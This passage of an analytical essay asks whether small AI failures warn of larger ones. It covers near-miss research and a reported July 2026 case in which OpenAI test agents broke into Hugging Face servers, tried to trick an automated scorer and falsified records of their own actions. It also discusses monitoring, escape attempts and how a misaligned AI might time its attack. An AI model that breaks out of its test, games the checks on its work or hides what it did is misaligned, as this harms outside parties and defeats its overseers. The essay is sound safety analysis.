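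They also deny that harm grows in proportion to ability. They write that primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. This is a good reason not to expect harm to grow smoothly, although the comparison leaves out the boats, balloons, aircraft and rockets that came in between. Anyone watching those would have had some warning but not much time, since people reached the moon 66 years after the first powered flight.

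Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in August 2025, when they could still say that AI systems had tried to escape only in contrived laboratory settings. They thought systems might show no unambiguously alarming behavior while they were still too weak to be dangerous. The break-in at a real company less than a year later counts against that suggestion, though it doesn't test their claim about superintelligence.

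People who expect warnings reply that early systems will try and fail, because developers replace their models often and a system may not be able to count on still being in use next year. In the example, the system has a 5% chance of success if it acts now and a 60% chance if it waits and is still there with the same aims. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of its still being there with those aims is more than about 8%. Below that, it should act now, and it will fail 95% of the time. This reply is weaker if the system expects its successors to share its aims, since they could act for it.

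AI systems also have uneven abilities, so one could be excellent at hacking but poor at judging its own chances. The agents in the July break-in made this kind of mistake. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the answers they needed but misunderstood the test's scoring. They kept attacking Hugging Face and gained nothing from it.

With many systems, only one has to misjudge its chances of success for people to get a warning. If 100 systems had hidden aims and each independently had a 3% chance of acting too soon, the chance of at least one early attempt would be about 95%. But if all 100 were copies of one model and made the same judgment, the chance would be 3%. The reply is therefore more convincing if companies use many different models.

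### Observations that would favor each side

The view that small failures come first would gain support if serious AI failures repeatedly had smaller precursors with the same cause. To avoid hindsight bias, developers could write down in advance which small failures they expect before each kind of large one, and later count how often they were right. The sizes of losses could also support the view. If 1,000 failures above $1 million included about 100 above $10 million, and about ten above $100 million came later, then losses ten times as large would be about a tenth as common, at least up to that size. Further support would come if researchers kept catching weak systems in attempts that had little chance of success.

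A large failure whose cause nobody had reported before would support the threshold view, especially if investigators had good records and still found no precursor. The view would also gain support from evidence inside a model that it had considered a harmful action and decided to wait.

Researchers could look for some thresholds directly by gradually connecting more agents in a sealed environment or giving them more permissions. The environment would have to be better sealed than the one OpenAI used in July. Damage that rose steadily would favor the first view, and a sudden jump would favor the second.

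A long period without small failures would be hard to interpret. Suppose one in ten new AI systems is dangerous, and safe systems never show early failures. If 80% of dangerous systems show early failures, a system with a clean record has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If only 10% of them do, the chance is about 9%, barely lower than the initial 10%.

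## Whether small failures teach the right lesson in time

Even if a small failure comes first, it helps prevent a larger one only if people notice it, find the right cause, change practice wherever the same danger exists, and finish before the larger failure happens. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, all four succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

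More warnings help if each one gives people a fresh chance to learn. With three independent warnings, the chance of learning from at least one is about 79%. But people may misread all three for the same reason, in which case the extra warnings add almost nothing.

The longer a repair takes, the more likely it is that a larger failure will happen first. If larger failures occur at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of finishing a repair that takes t years before the first one is e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.2 a year, that chance is about 90% for a six-month repair and about 55% for a three-year repair.

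### Feeling safer after a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

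Promotion within an organization works rather like market selection. A manager who lets an AI agent work unchecked for a year and nearly loses the customer records may be promoted alongside one who ran the same project safely.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover that could damage its wheels. One group read failure data, while another read the same data plus a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about the near misses felt less at risk and chose the more dangerous option more often.

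Some of this could be sensible. Suppose you think a storm has either a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, and consider the two equally likely. Your estimate of the risk is then 25%. If the rover survives a storm, the 10% figure becomes more likely, and your estimate should fall to 22%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure had become less probable.

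How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how they describe it to themselves. In later research, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). If an AI agent deletes a test database because someone mistyped the name of the real one, a manager can conclude that the safeguards worked or that only a typo saved the real database.

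These were short exercises with invented stakes. Real organizations keep records and employ safety staff, so they might do better.

### The near misses that airlines ignored

Airlines learn from only some near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyzed US airline data from 1990 to 2007 using a fixed-effects Poisson regression. This method suits counts of rare events and compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines do not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that carried no clear sign of serious danger.

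*U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, from Georgetown's McDonough School of Business, gives two conditions for learning from near misses. The near miss has to be of a kind people recognize, and they have to know that this kind has caused accidents before.

Southwest Flight 1455 shows how a risky practice can come to seem normal when it causes no harm. On March 5, 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft broke through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had landed this way before without trouble.

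Even a careful count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Researchers used one month of data from four airports to count how often aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground, but no two aircraft collided on the taxiways.

| Airport | Close encounters | Aircraft interactions | Encounters per 100,000 interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
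| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

Atlanta had the most close encounters, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. Memphis might be the most dangerous of the four, or its controllers might be unusually good at moving aircraft close together. Five encounters in a month are also too few to conclude much.

A new kind of AI failure meets neither condition for learning, because nobody has a category for it yet and no accident has shown that this kind of failure is dangerous. The airline results suggest that companies will learn quickly from the second or third serious AI failure of a given kind, but that won't help if the first is irreversible.

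### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA noticed the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger more than four years before the disaster. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the engineers had not expected hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, so they accepted damage of that size. When later flights came back with worse damage, they accepted that too after similar analysis. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

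The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and each accepted departure from the design became the standard for judging the next one. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. NASA had many procedures, so her account gives reason to worry that procedures alone will not be enough.

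The engineers also had the evidence they needed to find the cause. Challenger launched at about 36°F, and the evening before, some of them had argued that the cold would stop the rings from sealing. But the discussion focused on flights that had come back with damage, which included both warm and cold launches, so the link with temperature looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster looked at all 24 earlier flights. Rings had shown damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on all three of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven launches with damage would include all three of the coldest would have been less than 2%.

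People may also stop reporting what they notice. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen on anomalies during two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. Staff were more likely to report near misses in periods when NASA put safety ahead of other goals. A year with few reports may therefore be a sign that safety has lost priority.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

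In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents using these models reached the public internet on July 8, and on July 11 they began running their own commands on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were surprised to find that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

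The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials for several internal services. Within 13 hours of first controlling part of one server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never went into use.

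Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools that sort security alerts. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so they switched to a freely available model on their own machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify whose it was. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, advised users to replace their access tokens, and reported the matter to law enforcement.

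OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside their own network. A day later they found that their agents had held the credentials Hugging Face knew an intruder had stolen. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. According to Rescana (2026), a summary by a security vendor, the customer content affected at Hugging Face was limited to five datasets, all related to cybersecurity tests.

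Hugging Face took a fairly forgiving view. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). These statements are reassuring about motive, but less so about what a system can do while pursuing a harmless goal.

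### The warnings OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI noticed several of the smaller failures that led up to the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The company acted on July 5, after the agents' activity had made an internal service unusable. Its responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

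The responders had repaired real software faults, but the agents' tendencies remained. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded the research model for probing systems outside its task, and that its agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI's other team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but that knowledge did not reach the people leading the response on July 5, who did not understand that it was happening.

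OpenAI's public account of the agents' motive also changed. On July 21 the company said that the models had been trying to get test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The difference affects the fix, because a company that believes the first account might only hide its answers better, whereas if the second is right, agents may try to deceive whatever checks their work.

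OpenAI already used software to read the written reasoning of many of its models and flag worrying plans, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

The alert that finally set off OpenAI's response came from an attack on its own systems, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had harmed only outsiders, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect them with the attack. (Hugging Face's own investigation could still have led there, since it had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.)

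Other companies had similar warnings. In May 2026 METR published a report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. Readers of the report could have recognized the July break-in as the same kind of incident, but the report did not prevent it.

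### What changed afterwards

OpenAI mainly lost research time. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behavior) on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI described the loss as significant but gave no figure.

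It also began to require monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they now have to pause the activity. This may be the most important change, because staff now have to justify continuing. The June 27 test went on because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

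Some things that happened after the incident would probably have happened anyway.

| Change | Link to the incident | Kind of response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI withdraws the research model and pauses training | Direct, by OpenAI's own account | Company's decision |
| OpenAI widens its monitoring | Partial, since OpenAI also cites the abilities of its next model, Astra | Company's decision |
| Anthropic searches its old test logs | Direct, since it followed OpenAI's disclosure | Voluntary |
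| California holds a hearing in August | Direct, since legislators asked about the incident | Political |
| California agencies recommend wider reporting in November | Partial, since the state cites many escapes from tests | Political |
| Senators propose liability for hacking by AI agents | Probable, since the bill addresses this kind of event | Political |
| The FRONTIER Act goes to House committees on July 23 | Weak, since this was two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Political, already under way |
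| Anthropic gives METR staff internal access in October | Unclear | Voluntary |

None of these changes required OpenAI to lose customers to a more careful rival. Customers had little reason to leave, since OpenAI reported no effect on their data or its products, and most of the outside damage fell on Hugging Face. Fear of future losses may still have influenced OpenAI. A bank choosing an AI supplier would want to know that the supplier's agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI's managers surely realized this. But the bank could know about the break-in only because the two companies had published what happened.

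It is also unclear whether OpenAI's repairs address the right cause. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment from it, but their work did not cover the earlier incidents or the planned repairs. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such failures.

### Whether preventing small failures removes useful warnings

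In September 2026 a writer on AI safety concluded from the incident that preventing visible failures leads companies and governments to put less effort into safety, because worry about such failures motivates that effort. If this lost effort cancels out the benefit of prevention, the work achieves nothing. It could even do slight harm if it removes pressure for deeper work, such as learning how to control systems far more capable than today's.

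The argument applies only while AI systems are too weak to seize control, because after that a failure might leave nobody to warn. It also does not apply to work that leaves the number of warnings unchanged, such as research on how to verify an international treaty.

A hypothetical example shows when the argument would be right. Suppose companies have ten visible incidents a year and would face a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe if they learned nothing from them. Each incident prompts enough deeper work to cut the remaining chance by 5%, so ten incidents lower it to about 1.2%. If a filter prevents eight of the incidents without affecting their cause, the other two lower the chance only to about 1.8%, which is about 50% higher than without the filter.

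The filter would have to prevent about a third of catastrophes directly to make up for this, but only about 8% if each incident prompted just a 1% cut. The argument therefore depends on how much people learn from each incident.

OpenAI's record suggests firms learn little from small failures. The events of May and June caused no pause in training, so preventing them would have removed little pressure on the company to reform. The July break-in changed a great deal, so preventing it might have delayed some real improvements. The company also gave Astra's abilities as a separate reason for stronger safeguards, so some of the pressure would have existed without any incident.

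Monitoring is a better way to get the warnings from small failures than letting the failures happen. A monitor that catches an agent trying to break out of a test prevents the harm and still gives staff a record of the attempt. The public and the government would lose the warning only if the company kept that record to itself. A legal duty to report such attempts would solve much of this problem, though California's current law does not cover most of them.

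I find the argument more convincing as a reason to publish near misses than as a reason not to prevent them. Allowing small failures would harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, and nobody can be sure that the next failure will stay small.

### Warnings and ready plans

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a limited disaster would not bring reform by itself, because people recognize an event as a warning only if they already understand the danger. If an AI system killed patients in several hospitals, for example, early reports might blame a power cut in one and a faulty update in another. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped paying attention.

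Something like this happened briefly in July 2026. For four days, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was, and thought it might be a model that somebody had stripped of its restrictions. If the stolen credentials had not matched, people might still think a criminal was responsible. They would have drawn useful lessons about defending against hackers, but not about testing AI models.

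Reformers also need a proposal ready when people start paying attention. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major changes tend to come when a recognized problem, a worked-out proposal and favorable political conditions coincide, and that these opportunities are short.

In 1933 the American government began pressing Congress to replace a weak drug law from 1906, but the bill stalled for years. In the autumn of 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed the new law the following June, adding a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. Without the existing bill, the reform would probably have taken longer and might not have happened.

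This is one successful case, and having a plan ready is clearly not enough. Several AI bills were already drafted in the autumn of 2026, but Congress had passed none of the main ones by December 4. California moved faster, perhaps because it already had a reporting law and an office to run it, so officials could propose extending that system instead of creating a new one.

A lack of plans can also lead to bad reform. A legislature in a hurry may ban only what was in the news, such as a particular kind of cybersecurity test, even though the same agents could still cause trouble in ordinary training.

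### How to tell whether the lesson was learned

The best evidence that firms learn from small failures would be fewer repeat failures of the same kind at several companies, not only at OpenAI. Like other counts of AI incidents, this number would mean little without data on how much the companies used their agents.

A low count of escapes is convincing only if the companies would have noticed them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records they checked contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but the falsified records would also mislead a human investigator.

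Companies could estimate how many AI escape attempts they miss by staging some without telling the staff who watch for them. If staff caught 12 of 20 staged attempts, or 60%, then nine recorded real attempts would suggest a true total of about 15. Real attempts could be harder to spot than staged ones, which would make the true total higher.

Another useful measure is the time between the first sign and the decision to stop. OpenAI's internal team saw agents reaching the internet around May 26, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days later, on July 19. A developer that stopped within an hour of seeing the same signs would have learned something from OpenAI's experience, while one that patched the software and restarted two days later would not have.

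These comparisons all depend on when the failures happened. Anthropic's three cases came to light after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had happened before Anthropic searched its logs, so they don't show whether it had learned from the break-in. An escape that began in 2027, at a company whose engineers had read OpenAI's technical report, would be much stronger evidence that the lesson had not spread.

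## Whether harmful delegation to AI can be reversed

Learning that it was a mistake to give AI a job helps only if people can take the job back. OpenAI withdrew its research model within a week of the alert, partly because nobody outside the company depended on it. A hospital that had let AI choose drug doses for ten years would find it harder to withdraw the AI, because the pharmacists who used to choose them might have retired or forgotten how.

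### What is permanent and what is only costly

| What stands in the way | What people would need | Permanent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths, or the loss of something irreplaceable | Nothing would work | Yes |
| Lost human skills | Time, and teachers or good records | Only if no teachers or records remain |
| Other systems that rely on the AI | Money to rebuild them, perhaps all at once | No, but possibly very expensive |
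| Lost political power to change course | A way to regain that power | Possibly |
| Rivals who gain when one firm withdraws | A law or agreement that binds the rivals too | No |

Suppose a country needs 1,000 people who can run its power grid by hand, and only 20 are left. If each trains four others every two years, and the new people then teach too, the country will have more than 1,000 within six years. Starting with two experts would take eight years, so losing nine tenths of the experts adds only two years. If the last two are also lost, the country might have to work everything out again from old manuals.

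But six years is far too long to go without electricity. People can relearn lost skills while the AI still works, but if it fails before they do, the failure could become an irreversible catastrophe.

Competition is a different kind of obstacle to reversing delegation. In the earlier example of two firms, if the careless one restored its checks, it would be about 35% smaller after ten years than if it had continued without them. If a law required every firm to have these checks, the careless firm could restore its own without losing ground to rivals.

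Delegating political power is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because people need that power to pass laws reversing harmful delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence over society's direction, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. Depending on AI, or handing over control for a while, does not meet this definition.

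### How people could lose control without an accident

People could be permanently disempowered without a disaster. In *Position*, a paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. A later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, summarizes the reasoning. Economies and states serve people mostly because they need them, for example as workers and taxpayers, and they have less reason to do so once human thinking is no longer useful to them.

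A tax office might let AI draft its letters, then check returns, then decide appeals. Each step would save money and give taxpayers quicker answers. If each step hands AI 5% of the decisions that people still make, then after 30 steps people make only about 21% of the original decisions.

When every step in delegating control to AI is profitable, the market has no failure to punish, and there may be no near miss to report either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity has no central authority or agreed goals, so many delegations that are sensible locally can together cause a loss of control that nobody chose.

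*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much for so long that institutions would rationally keep the AI. It does not specify where the threshold lies. Rebuilding would still be possible beyond it, but if nobody is willing to do it, the result is much the same as if it were impossible. The paper also warns that a formal right to challenge AI decisions could make matters worse, because if challenges almost never succeed, the procedure mainly makes people comfortable with further delegation.

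### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that people would still own the companies and the computers. Even if nobody earned wages, income from AI would go to its owners, and governments could tax and redistribute it. A few people might become enormously powerful, but some humans would remain in charge. One guess in the notes is that, if developers learn to make AI do what they intend, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

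Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, and that this state would no longer need its citizens' work. They also doubt that formal authority guarantees real power, since the British government still acts in the name of a king who has little power over it. That example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through open conflict, and Charles I was beheaded.

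It might not matter much to most people whether control had passed to a few dozen owners or to no human at all, since they could not reverse either outcome by voting.

According to the notes, a slow danger also gives people time to understand it, and truthful AI advisers could warn leaders where they were heading. This is a strong objection if leaders can cooperate. If they can't, a leader who holds back may lose influence to one who doesn't, as in Tan's model of a race. Some leaders might also knowingly accept wealth and power for life in exchange for losing control later.

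Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to fight back. He criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including forces that speed it up but ignoring those that slow it down, such as protests, strikes and differences between countries. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect was often short-lived, so these cases don't show that resistance succeeds. Differences between countries may matter more, because if one country keeps people in charge of its courts and ministries, others have a model to copy.

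### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has a drawback that is easy to overlook. In one of their examples, people can log a preserved redwood forest later but cannot restore a logged one, so preserving it keeps both choices open while they learn what the forest is worth. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

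Suppose a country could let AI run its power grid and close the human control rooms. Over five years, the country would gain $10 billion if the system is sound and lose $30 billion if it has a hidden flaw. The chance of a flaw is 20%, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or $2 billion. Tests will show by the end of the five years whether the system is flawed, and the country will then face the same choice for the next five years.

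- If the country adopts the system now and cannot go back, it expects to gain $2 billion in each period, or $4 billion in total.
- If it waits, it gains nothing at first but later adopts the system only if it is sound. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 10, or $8 billion.
- If it adopts now and can go back, it expects $2 billion in the first period and $8 billion in the second, or $10 billion in total.

Waiting is worth twice as much as adopting irreversibly, even though adopting looks profitable in both periods. A country that had already decided to adopt would gain from paying up to $6 billion to keep its control rooms ready to reopen. But if keeping them ready cost more than $2 billion, a country that had not yet decided would do better to wait.

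### Slow adoption or learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They model industries that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students. In their model, gradual adoption is best because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

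In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the new technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to extend it to every industry. If it grows at 3.8%, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

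A more capable technology should spread more slowly, at least when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. It does more damage if it proves harmful, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay loses fairly little. The size of this effect depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the rate at which society discounts the future. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% forever has a present value of about $71, while damage that grows at 3.8% has a present value of $500.

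Firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology could correct this. As a share of an industry's output, the tax would be:

tax = μλη(δ − γ) / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The yearly damage is δ times the industry's output, and the firm bears a share γ of that damage. ρ is the discount rate, and g is the growth rate of the new technology.

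In an industry where the damage would be four times its output and the firm would bear half, the tax starts at about 71% of output, using the 2.6% growth rate and the other values above. If the chance of being unable to switch back were 5% instead of 50%, the tax would be about 7%. Cutting this chance tenfold reduces the tax as much as making a disaster ten times less likely.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society learns about the harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes people more likely to notice it. This assumption changes the best choice for the power grid. The table shows the expected gain over both periods, in billions of dollars.

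| Choice now | If tests reveal the flaw | If only use reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 8 | 2 |
| Adopt everywhere, with no way back | 4 | 4 |
| Adopt in two thirds of the country, with no way back | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Adopt everywhere, with a way back | 10 | 10 |

If people can discover a flaw only by using the system, the country learns nothing by waiting. If adoption can't be reversed, the best choice is to adopt the system in two thirds of the country, because people will probably notice a flaw while the other third can still avoid it. Some adoption can be worthwhile even when adopting without learning anything would lose money on average. If the chance of a flaw were 26%, for example, trying the system in just under half of the country would have an expected gain of about $1.4 billion.

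The right assumption probably depends on the harm. A test can show that an agent breaks out of its sandbox, but it can't easily show what happens to a profession after ten years of relying on AI. Gans similarly says that laboratories may miss how people change their behavior in response to a technology.

Gans's argument doesn't extend to irreversible catastrophe, and he is mainly concerned with more familiar harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. If the first sign of a flaw is the catastrophe itself, wider use reveals the flaw too late to help. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning but might also raise the risk. Gans suggests keeping several kinds of AI in development so that people can switch if the main one proves harmful.

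### Measured losses of skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI to help spot growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

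The study was not randomized, so something else may have caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published criticisms, including that the patients differed between the two periods and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. In contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), another small study, found that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it.

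Randomized experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that making help cheaper led people to ask for more of it, and that people who asked did worse once it was gone. (Those people chose to ask, so they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.)

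How people use AI also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse once it was taken away. A version of the AI designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. However, according to the paper, such experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

Lost skills may be fairly easy to recover. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, argues that the remedy is simple in principle because people can resume the practice that AI replaced. It also argues that the loss is easy to detect because performance gets worse, but this is true only if somebody tests people without the AI. The Polish researchers could measure a decline because the centers still did some colonoscopies without AI.

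Some lost skills may not matter. The surgeon Nabil Chehade said at a Newsweek event that he used to worry about younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He found that the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many complications without opening the abdomen (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). This is reassuring as long as the technology is available, but less so if one faulty update could stop every surgical robot in a country.

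*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment.

### Organizations that took work back

Some companies have already reversed decisions to delegate work to AI. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologized and canceled plans to cut 45 call-center jobs, after a union said calls were rising despite the bank's new voice bot. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 the company began recruiting people for customer service again because quality had suffered.

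These cases support the view that business pressure can correct ordinary mistakes. Callers noticed the poor service, the harm was small, and plenty of people still had the skills to handle the calls.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, before anything had gone wrong, because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and could help with the new course. Restoring the subject would have been harder if both academies had dropped it.

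### What would settle the matter

Running essential services without AI would directly test whether people can take back control. People have managed without computers after cyberattacks. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and switching the power on by hand. When an attack disabled computers at the aluminum company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, some plants switched to manual operation, and retired workers came back to help.

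Norsk Hydro could call on people who had learned the work before computers took it over. Such people will become rarer, so a successful drill in 2026 is weak evidence that the same drill would succeed in 2036. If hospitals repeated the same drill every year and the time they needed to restore normal service rose from four hours to two days, they would know they were becoming more dependent on AI, even if the AI had never failed.

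The number and length of the drills also matter. If 20 hospitals each ran for three days without AI and all of them coped, a regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar hospitals would fail. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 successful drills. A three-day drill would show little about a three-month outage, when staff are exhausted and neighboring hospitals have the same problem.

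Researchers could test whether lost skills return by repeating the colonoscopy study with randomly chosen doctors, then taking the AI away for six months and measuring detection again. Regulators could choose between the two models of adoption by recording whether tests or ordinary use first revealed each harm.

To test whether people still have the political power to reverse course, which drills can't show, a legislature could decide to withdraw a cheap, convenient AI system, such as one that rules on welfare appeals, and return the work to human officials. If agencies regularly carried out such decisions, that would be evidence against gradual disempowerment. Keeping the AI because no official could do the job any more, or because the savings had already gone into other budgets, would be evidence for it.
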